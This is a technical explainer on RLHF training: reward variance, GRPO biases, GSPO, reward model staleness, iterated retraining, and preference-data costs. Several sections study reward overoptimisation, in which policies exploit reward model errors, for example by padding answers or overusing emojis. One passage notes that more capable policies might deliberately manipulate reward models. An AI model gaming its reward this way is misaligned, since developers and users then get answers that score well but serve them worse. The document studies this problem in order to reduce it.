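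They studied reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the answers that the policy is likely to write to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

If the likely answers all score about the same, each score is close to the average and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the scores' average variance at the start of training. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the reward model's score and the reward that developers care about.

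A reward model can therefore be perfectly accurate and still train a policy very poorly. It could rank every pair of answers correctly but give nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, with large gaps only for answers the policy almost never produces. Score variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model can suit one language model and not another.

To test this, Razin and colleagues needed to know the "true" reward, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained several reward models on its preferences, varying the share of pairs that were on-policy, meaning that the starting policy had written both answers. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also altered ArmoRM to keep its rankings but bring its scores closer together. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they measured:

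| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with less spread | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on each reward. Training on the version of ArmoRM with less spread raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model worked better than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and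 accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the correlation with accuracy is negative partly because they deliberately included an accurate model with little spread.

High variance is also of little use if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score but did not lead to a higher true reward. Long training with a learned reward model can also make the true reward stall or fall, so the advantage of high variance is mainly speed.

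The main runs used RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions carry over to GRPO. However, GRPO's division enlarges small gaps between scores to full size, which should help the policy learn when the gaps are all correct, as in the altered ArmoRM, but amplifies errors when they are mostly noise. For GRPO, the useful measure of a reward model is therefore probably the spread in its scores relative to its errors, both measured on the policy's own answers. Standard benchmarks don't measure this. In the table, the reward models trained on more on-policy pairs do better on the policy's answers and, at the extreme, much worse on the dataset's answers, so a benchmark built from other models' answers could favour the wrong reward model.

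### The biases from dividing by length and by spread

The factor $1/|y_i|$ in the GRPO objective gives every answer the same total weight, regardless of length. Suppose two bad answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token in the short answer then has a weight of −0.01, and each token in the long one has −0.001. GRPO therefore penalizes long bad answers less per token than short ones, and it rewards short good answers more per token than long ones. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), this helps explain why answers keep growing during GRPO training, which many people had interpreted as a sign of deeper reasoning.

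The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantage is then the score minus the group's average. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Dr. GRPO kept answer length under control and made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. Switching from GRPO to PPO doesn't reliably remove the length bias, because several popular libraries, including OpenRLHF, had it in their PPO code even though PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

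Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers score alike, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls a difficulty bias. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), eight answers are marked right or wrong and split 7 to 1. The single wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven right ones get 0.38 each, so the absolute values add up to 5.3. In an even split, every advantage is 1 or −1 and the total is 8. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. The division therefore raises the relative weight of the nearly decided prompt, but the evenly split one still counts for more. The effect is less dramatic than *What Broke & Why* suggests when it describes the formula as loudest on nearly decided prompts.

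With eight answers and right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all the scores are equal, so the distortion is at most a factor of about 1.5, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* also calculates. A learned reward model has no such limit, since its scores in one group might differ by 5 and in the next by 0.01. This probably explains why dividing by the standard deviation made little difference on maths problems and did harm with a learned reward model. Most tests of Dr. GRPO use checkable maths, so they understate how much the choice matters in RLHF. For example, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1B model on GSM8K and got 52.9% and 54.4% from two Dr. GRPO runs, against 52.6% from standard GRPO.

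Dr. GRPO's advantages scale with the raw scores, so the learning rate and KL coefficient have to suit the reward model, as they do in PPO. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a sensible compromise. It standardizes the overall scale but still produces larger advantages in a group with clear winners than in a group of near-ties.

### What GSPO changes

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), developed by Alibaba's Qwen team, addresses a different weakness. GRPO gives a whole answer one score but computes and clips a separate probability ratio for every token. These token ratios are noisy, and the noise builds up over long answers. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

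$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

GSPO clips whole answers instead of individual tokens. If one token in a 100-token answer becomes three times as likely and the rest stay the same, GRPO's ratio for that token is 3, far outside the clipping range, while GSPO's ratio for the whole answer is only 1.01.

This helps most with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. After an update, the same token may go through different experts, and its probability can jump. The Qwen team found that GRPO would not converge properly on such models unless they recorded which experts each token had used and replayed those choices during training. GSPO made this unnecessary, and models learned faster with it than with GRPO, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The benefit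 may come mostly from clipping whole answers, since training curves in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) mostly overlapped whether or not the update was also weighted by the answer's ratio.

GSPO doesn't fix the biases that Dr. GRPO targets. It still divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, as the formula in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, and *HISPO* (2026) derives a gradient for it that still contains the factor $1/|y_i|$. When training takes only one gradient step per batch, all the ratios are 1 and GSPO gives the same update as GRPO. GSPO will therefore do little to help developers whose problem is a noisy reward model.

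### When a value model is still worth having

GRPO's group average estimates how well the policy does on a prompt, but it can't identify where an answer went right or wrong. A good value model can do this, which helps most when answers are long and a single step decides the outcome. In the maths experiments by Yuan and colleagues, PPO beat GRPO only after they fixed the value model's training, so a value model is worth using only if developers train it carefully.

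A value model also helps when each attempt takes a long time. An agent may work for an hour on a task in a computer environment, and GRPO needs several attempts at the same task before it can compute any advantages. A value model learns from all tasks, so it can supply a baseline for a single attempt.

The case for PPO is weaker for ordinary chat answers scored by a reward model. Extra samples take little compute, answers are fairly short, and *Hista and Numca* found that PPO's value predictions tend towards the prompt's average score. GRPO or a close variant is the better default for these answers, with effort going into the reward model instead of a value model.

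### A current example: Rufus-Air

In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's open recipe, for example, the policy is GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 106B parameters, of which 12B are active for any token. RLHF is the last of eight training stages, after reasoning, coding, instruction following and several kinds of agent task. It is meant to make the final answers concise, helpful and harmless, because answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming more useful.

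The team collected no preference data of its own. It used an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations with human preference labels. Training uses only the prompts, because the policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them.

Each round uses 768 prompts with five answers each, 3,840 in total, and the policy takes two gradient steps on them at a learning rate of one millionth. Answers can run to 30,000 tokens. The policy runs on eight machines with eight H200 GPUs each, and the reward model runs on a ninth. The published settings for this stage don't include a KL coefficient. The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29, by which point the reward model had scored roughly 111,000 answers. Groups of five are small compared with the 64 in *DeepSeekMath* or the 16 to 64 in this recipe's other reinforcement learning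 stages, so each group's average and spread are rough estimates. The large number of prompts per round partly makes up for this.

A linear length penalty lowers the score of answers that are too long, but only when the raw score is positive. The zero point of the reward therefore matters, even though GRPO otherwise cancels any constant added to every score in a group. Moving all the scores from just below zero to just above it would switch the penalty on. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no natural zero, so the penalty may apply to some kinds of prompt and not others for no principled reason. Scores can shift widely between datasets, with preferred answers averaging −4.23 in HH-RLHF and 17.06 in Arena Human Preference.

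The stage improved open-ended answers considerably. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on other skills changed little. In the run's own tests, IFBench, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, went from 80.0 to 80.7, AIME 2024 went from 85.0 to 83.75, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0.

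This result depended heavily on the choice of prompts. When the team trained on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts, the model got noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding and instruction following. They removed every example whose recorded answers were missing, empty or otherwise broken, which cut the set from 112,052 examples to 75,815. Training never uses those answers, so the filter presumably works because broken answers tend to accompany broken prompts.

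HelpSteer3, a dataset with more varied and complex prompts, also gave poor results. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined, and the team concluded that the reward model couldn't score those prompts reliably. HelpSteer3 had looked like the best choice because its preferred and rejected answers differed by 6.7 points on average, compared with 4.2 in HH-RLHF. A wide gap between recorded answers evidently doesn't guarantee that the reward model can rank the policy's own answers, which is what GRPO needs. Prompts that tested instruction following or agent skills were similarly unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't determine whether an answer had met a complex set of constraints.

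Creative writing remained weak despite the large gain. The official release of GLM-4.5-Air, which started from the same base model, scored 60.3% on the same test. The team had not tried a reward model tuned for style.

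## Why does a reward model go stale, and does retraining fix it?

A reward model can go stale for two reasons. First, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and as training changes the policy, the policy's answers become less like the ones in that set. Second, developers change what they want. After a launch, they may decide that answers should be shorter, or that refusals they once approved are overcautious, but the reward model still predicts the old preference.

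If the policy has changed, developers need comparisons of its new answers. If the standard for judging answers has changed, they need new labels, and some of the old labels are now wrong.

Accuracy can fall within weeks. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta built 15 successive versions of a model that plays chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, collecting human comparisons along the way. They tested each reward model on earlier and later batches of comparisons:

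| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

These comparisons used saved conversations. When annotators chatted with the character live, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3% on the October batch, where guessing would score 50%. Retraining on each new batch restored accuracy on that batch and barely reduced it on older ones.

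The table can't fully separate the two causes. Meta kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant, so most of the drop probably came from new policies and prompts. But the guidelines changed at times, for instance after one model version used too many emojis.

Noisy test labels can also hide a reward model's improvement. In a separate test by Nie and colleagues, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to only 60.2% on pairs labeled by one annotator each, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where three annotators agreed. A team checking for staleness should therefore use a test set with labels that several annotators agree on, even if its training labels are noisier.

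### How far the policy's movement can magnify an error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on the damage from a moving policy. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the kind of data it was trained on. Its average error on the current policy's answers is then at most $C\epsilon$, where

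$$C=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^2\right]}.$$

The ratio compares how often a prompt and answer occur now with how often they occurred in the training data. If nothing has changed, $C$ is 1.

Suppose 10% of the answers in the training data were bulleted lists, and the policy now writes lists 90% of the time. If nothing else has changed, $C$ is 2.8, so a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could become an average error of 0.14. If lists made up only 1% of the training data, $C$ would be 9 and the average error could reach 0.45. These are worst cases, and the real error may be much smaller. For answers that could never have appeared in the training data, the theorem gives no limit.

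Tang and colleagues also split $C$ into one factor for prompts and one for answers. A reward model can therefore go stale when users start asking for different things, even if the policy's weights never change. The theorem assumes a fixed standard of quality. If developers change that standard, $\epsilon$ grows, and the reward model is wrong even before the policy changes.

### How length bias turns into overoptimisation

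Random errors in the scores do limited harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. When quality and noise are both normally distributed, the share of any rise in the score that reflects better quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

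If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of the rise in score is real, so quality still improves, though more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if the reward model has an error that the policy can keep increasing in the same direction.

Length is the standard example. Suppose the labelled answers are between 50 and 300 words long, and people tend to prefer longer ones because they contain more information. The reward model learns to add a point for every 100 words. The policy's answers start at about 200 words. Its longer rollouts score above average, so they get positive advantages, and its answers get longer. People like the change up to 300 words.

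The reward model's training data has no comparisons in which a padded answer of more than 300 words lost, so the score keeps rising by one point per 100 words, even as real quality levels off and then declines. When answers reach 600 words, the score is four points higher than at the start of training, but people would prefer the 300-word answer.

Gao and colleagues report this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one was better. Meta tries to prevent it by filtering out preference pairs that differ greatly in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model can't rely on either.

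Correcting for length alone may not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on length, but a length correction didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Presumably the policy then exploits some other feature.

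Version 12 of Meta's character model is a rare public example of overoptimisation in production. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. On internal prompts, the figure was 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%, and the share of people using the characters barely changed.

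The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. This limit is a rule of thumb from eight releases, so other teams would need to find their own. It is also uncertain which habit caused the damage. Emoji use had jumped by version 12, but it was already high in version 11, and version 11 still raised engagement depth by 18.2%.

### The 2022 scaling curves

Gao and colleagues would have needed far too many human labels to measure overoptimisation precisely, so they used a 6B-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained reward models of 3M to 3B parameters on 90% of them. They then trained a 1.2B-parameter policy against each reward model with PPO and tracked the policy's gold score.

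Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. The gold score, relative to its value at the start, closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$ with a gain of $b\,d^*$, and then declines. It is back where it started at $e$ times the peak distance, which is 7.4 times the KL divergence. With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20, and has vanished by 148. The score from the trained reward model goes on rising throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$.

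They also tested best-of-n sampling, which samples $n$ answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score then followed $d(a-b\,d)$. They chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at 60,000. This makes the curves more convincing than if the formula had been fitted to all the results afterward.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A single pass over four times as many comparisons also gave a much better gold score, but four passes over the original comparisons gave no better score than one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

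The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

A recent study adds the amount of data to the formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70B gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models of 0.6B to 4B parameters on them. They find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

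$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The formula also gives a rule for how far to let the policy move. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and going further risks overoptimisation.

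The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The results come from best-of-n sampling and reweighting stored answers, so no policy was trained.

All of the comparisons also came from the same starting policy, and the theory assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without using earlier labels. The slow growth therefore applies to collecting more of the same data. Comparisons of a newer policy's answers may help much more, which is the main argument for retraining in rounds.

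### Retraining in rounds

Iterated RLHF repeats the whole cycle. Developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model, and run reinforcement learning again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the gold score rises by an extra

$$b\,d\log k.$$

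In the example above, with a total distance of 4.48, the gain would be 1.79 with one round, 3.03 with two and 4.28 with four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested. It also predicts no benefit for the part of the error that comes from random noise.

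Anthropic used this approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its reward model was unreliable for high-scoring answers, and the team blamed a lack of data on such answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, explains that this gap is to be expected because the first comparisons come from the initial model, whose answers mostly deserve low scores.

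Anthropic therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from its newest models, added these comparisons to the data and trained again. To keep the data varied, it deployed several snapshots from different stages of training at once. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on the original data alone. However, the new models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using newer models' answers.

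Meta did much the same for Llama 2 in 2023. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both companies typically ran a new round every week, and Meta kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in its training data throughout. *RLHF Deciphered* calls the process effective but expensive and slow, since every round needs new human labels.

Prompts also need refreshing. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on two sets of prompts, one from users' conversations with the latest deployed version and one from conversations with older versions. In a test with real users, the model trained on the newer prompts achieved 10.6% more engagement depth than the one trained on the older prompts. The prompts include the deployed model's earlier replies, so they change whenever the model does.

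### DeepSeekMath's loop

*DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version of GRPO. After a round of training, the policy generates new answers, which become training data for the reward model. The reward model continues training from its current weights on a mixture that includes 10% old data, so that it retains what it learned earlier. The current policy then becomes the new reference model, and GRPO continues.

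Shao and colleagues ran two rounds on their 7B maths model. Accuracy improved considerably, with most of the gain in the first round.

The loop needed no new human comparisons because the reward model's labels came from checking answers. Its cost is therefore a poor guide to the cost of retraining for tone or helpfulness, where somebody has to judge the new answers. The loop also addresses only the staleness caused by changes in the policy, because the correct answer to a maths problem doesn't change.

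Resetting the reference model also makes the KL penalty measure drift from the latest policy instead of the original one, so a policy that moves a permitted distance in each round can end up far from where it began. This gives the policy room to keep improving when the reward is reliable, but it removes a safeguard when the reward is a learned one for open-ended answers.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

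Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the first systematic study of how overoptimisation develops over several rounds of RLHF. The policy was Pythia-410M, and the reward models had 70M or 160M parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7B reward model labelled them in place of humans. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

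Retraining helped. In the first round, the true score (from the 7B model) dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that divergence with every method of combining the data, as long as the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model each round. The gap between the two models' scores also narrowed from round to round.

**Combining data.** Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on all comparisons so far, on only the latest 1,000, and on a sample of 1,000 from all rounds. Training on all comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The mixed sample was slightly better than the latest data alone. Allowing each instruction to appear only once in the sample made little difference.

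Much of the advantage of using everything may come from having more data. By the fourth round, that reward model had about 4,000 comparisons, while the others had 1,000, fewer than Gao and colleagues found reward models needed to start learning much. The mixed sample is a fairer test of whether old comparisons stay useful, and it showed only a small benefit. A team with hundreds of thousands of comparisons might gain less from keeping all of them. Meta's results suggest that keeping them does little harm, since its reward models trained on all batches remained accurate on each one.

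**Combining reward models.** Developers can keep the old reward models instead of pooling data, and average the models' scores, take the lowest score, or average the models' weights. With 70M reward models, none of these methods was much better than using the newest reward model alone. With 160M models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better than they had at 70M, and by the fourth round they nearly matched pooling the data. Both methods require every old reward model to score every rollout, so scoring takes more compute with each round.

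Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round was the safest choice, and Anthropic also did this in 2022. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation. After they overoptimised again in the second round, their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, partly because their answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones.

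Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights worked better. Those policies improved steadily, though the most overoptimised runs still didn't recover. A full restart throws away the previous round's policy training, so the new policy has to learn everything again from the better reward model.

For a learned reward, the safest method in this study is to pool the data, train a new reward model and restart the policy. DeepSeekMath's loop instead continues training the existing reward model and policy, and keeps only a little old data. It could probably do this safely because its rewards were based on checkable answers.

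Some overoptimisation remained in every setup after four rounds of retraining, and for most methods the gains from retraining shrank after three. When Wolf and colleagues compared full score distributions instead of averages, the gap between the reward model's scores and the simulated labeller's still grew at high KL divergence in every round.

The policies in these runs also drifted further from the initial model than most developers would allow, because the KL coefficient was 0.0001 and barely penalized drift. A team that stops at a KL divergence of 20 would see less of the collapse and probably less benefit from the repair.

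The simulated labeller makes the results look cleaner than they would with people. Its labels are unaffected by fatigue and don't contradict each other, and its biases count as the truth here. If it favours long answers, a policy that learns to pad will appear to have improved. Gao and colleagues make the same point about their gold model, and add that reward models may share mistakes with each other.

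Gao and colleagues found that a 6B policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2B one, which suggests that policy size has little effect on where the peak falls, but they tested only those two sizes. They also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that a more capable policy might not follow the same curves.

Above all, the simulated labeller applies the same standard throughout, so the advice to keep all the data hasn't been tested under a changed standard. If developers used to reward long answers and now want short ones, pooling 50,000 old comparisons with 5,000 new ones would train a reward model that mostly scores long answers higher. Nie and colleagues say their old and new batches didn't conflict because their guidelines were consistent. If the standard did change, developers would have to relabel the affected pairs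 or drop them.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

Two methods from 2026 try to keep the reward model up to date during training, using only the policy's own rollouts.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's internal state. A small attention module combines the policy's last-layer hidden states for an answer with the reward model's own summary of that answer, and the scoring head turns the result into a score. After each policy update, R2M trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in every group as a preference pair. This training changes only the attention module and the scoring head, so the updates take little compute. A second term in the loss encourages larger differences between the scores in a group.

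With Llama-3-8B as the policy and GRPO as the algorithm, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5% to 35.6%. Updating only the scoring head, without the hidden states, gave 32.0%. On summaries of Reddit posts, R2M raised the win rate from 75.2% to 81.0%, while updating only the head lowered it to 67.0%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise removed the benefit.

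*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAVE, which doesn't need the hidden states. SAVE gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the policy's average score on a prompt. It labels answers that score well above this average as good and those well below it as bad, and discards those close to it. It then trains the reward model to widen the gap between the two groups' scores. At first SAVE uses only the answers furthest from the average, and it accepts closer ones as training continues.

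SAVE raised a strong 3B reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Training the same model further on an existing preference dataset raised it to 76.4%. Training it on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, much as R2M does but without the hidden states, raised it only to 76.1%. Wang and colleagues found that this pairing forces the scores of equally good answers apart, so the reward model learns superficial differences.

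The improved reward model also produced a better policy. A new Qwen3-4B policy trained with it reached a length-controlled win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for a policy trained with the original reward model. On Arena-Hard v2, the win rates were 33.9% and 30.2%. The policy had scored 31.9% before any reinforcement learning, so part of that gain only made up for the drop caused by ordinary GRPO.

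R2M did less well in Wang and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. On Qwen2.5-3B, which both teams used as a policy, Wang and colleagues found that R2M raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.1 points and lowered the raw win rate. The original paper reported a length-controlled gain of 3.1 points. The two teams used different reward models and evaluation settings, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the gains depend on the setup.

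R2M and SAVE both take their labels from the reward model's own scores. If the model wrongly gives a padded answer a high score, R2M can pick that answer as the winner of a pair, and SAVE will count it as good. Both methods can make a reward model more consistent and adapt it to new kinds of answers, as long as most of its scores are still right. Neither adds new evidence about what people prefer. They may delay the next round of labelling when the policy has shifted, but developers who have changed what they want still need new labels.

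## What does it cost to collect preference data?

Published prices for human comparisons range from $0.10 for one pair to about $500,000 for a contract, mainly because they cover different things. At the low end, the price covers someone choosing between two existing answers. A contract also covers recruiting, training, checking and managing annotators, as well as data that the buyer later throws away.

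### The steps in a round of collection

Developers first write a labelling guide, which tells annotators what makes one answer better than another. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert describes the guide as the specification that shapes the labels, though outsiders rarely see one. OpenAI published InstructGPT's guide in 2022 and later took it down. It contained pages of advice on ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

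Annotation guidelines can be very specific. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected about 40,000 comparisons. Annotators judging code had to check whether it had enough comments and followed the usual style conventions. Those working in languages other than English had to penalise answers in the wrong language. All annotators could search the web but could not use a language model.

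The developers then need prompts and two answers to each. NVIDIA took its prompts from public logs of real conversations and its answers from 17 models. A team retraining its reward model needs answers from its latest policy, so it has to keep that policy running while annotators work.

Recruitment comes next, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices involved, such as how many annotators to hire, what qualifications to require, and whether to remove people who give too many unexpected labels. New annotators also need calibration, which means practicing on trial tasks until they apply the guide as intended. For the first HelpSteer dataset, NVIDIA put applicants through a training course and accepted only those who passed a preliminary assignment.

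After that, annotators label the pairs, and the developers check the labels and discard bad ones. Much of this work recurs:

| Step | What happens in the next round |
|---|---|
| Writing the guide | Revise it if the standard changes or annotators misread it |
| Finding prompts | Replace some, because users' requests change |
| Sampling answers | Start again with the latest policy |
| Recruiting and calibrating | Repeat for new annotators and after changes to the guide |
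| Labelling | Repeat in full |
| Checking and discarding | Repeat in full |

Later rounds should therefore cost less than the first, but not dramatically less.

### What the price of a pair includes

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed labelling figures for the family of open reward models that Rufus-Air later used. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, costing roughly $8,000 to $80,000. This total is slightly too low because some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay.

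Several features of the project kept the price down. All the pairs came from existing public datasets, so the team didn't have to find prompts or generate answers. Language models had already written a short guideline for each pair and checked many of the factual answers. Annotators began with objective, uncontroversial questions and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. A team comparing two tactful replies from its own newest model would get few of these savings.

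Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, use a cost of $1.30 per human preference pair, roughly a hundred times what they pay for a pair that AI writes and labels. They take the figure from a 2022 Anthropic study by Ganguli and colleagues, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 and produced about 39,000 samples, or 45,000 in the public release. That is $1.54 or $1.33 per sample, and Banerjee and colleagues rounded down.

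The $1.30 covers only annotators' pay, is four years out of date, and comes from a total that was a minimum. But those crowdworkers held whole conversations, which takes longer than judging a pair of finished responses. The figure seems reasonable for planning the cost of one crowdworker's label, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

More demanding data costs more partly because annotators have to read and write more. In HelpSteer3, the average comparison contains about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each. This is around 1,000 words, compared with about 600 in the previous version of the dataset, and takes about four minutes to read, not counting time spent checking facts. HelpSteer3 annotators also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

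Having several people label each pair as a quality check multiplies the cost. Wang and colleagues required three to five independent labels for every pair. Even at $1.30 a label, three labels for each of the 40,476 published pairs would cost about $158,000, and many of these annotators were specialists. Science questions required a relevant degree, and coding questions required work experience as a software engineer. Two outside companies managed the more than 6,400 annotators, who came from 77 countries and regions.

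Current prices for specialist labels are hard to find, and Lambert's RLHF Book describes data collection as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. For a rough estimate, suppose a specialist earns $50 an hour and takes ten minutes to read a pair, check it and explain the choice. One label costs $8.33, and three labels for the same pair cost $25, before the vendor's costs and profit. The wage and the time are assumptions, but halving both would still leave a price of $6.25 per pair, almost five times the crowdwork figure.

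### The contract cycle

Many developers buy preference data from a vendor. Lambert estimates that a typical contract costs about $500,000. His RLHF Book describes a contract of this size as relatively small, with deliveries spread over about six weeks.

The work begins well before the vendor delivers any data. Vendors can organise only a limited number of annotators, and they favour customers who are famous or have large budgets. Buyers have to reserve maths and coding annotators weeks ahead, so they can't simply postpone collection if their model isn't ready. The buyer and vendor then agree on the annotation guide, including its corner cases and priorities.

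Data arrives in weekly batches, and the first weeks are largely for calibration. The buyer inspects the labels, trains on them, asks for corrections and throws out much of this early data. If the buyer discards the first two of six equal batches, each remaining pair costs 50% more. The buyer hopes to see the data improving its model by week four or five.

This works only if the team can train on a batch and evaluate the result within days. A team without a working training pipeline can't tell the vendor in time what to change. In the last weeks, it may still be paying for comparisons of outputs from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contributes to a final model, and regards this as a normal cost of doing business.

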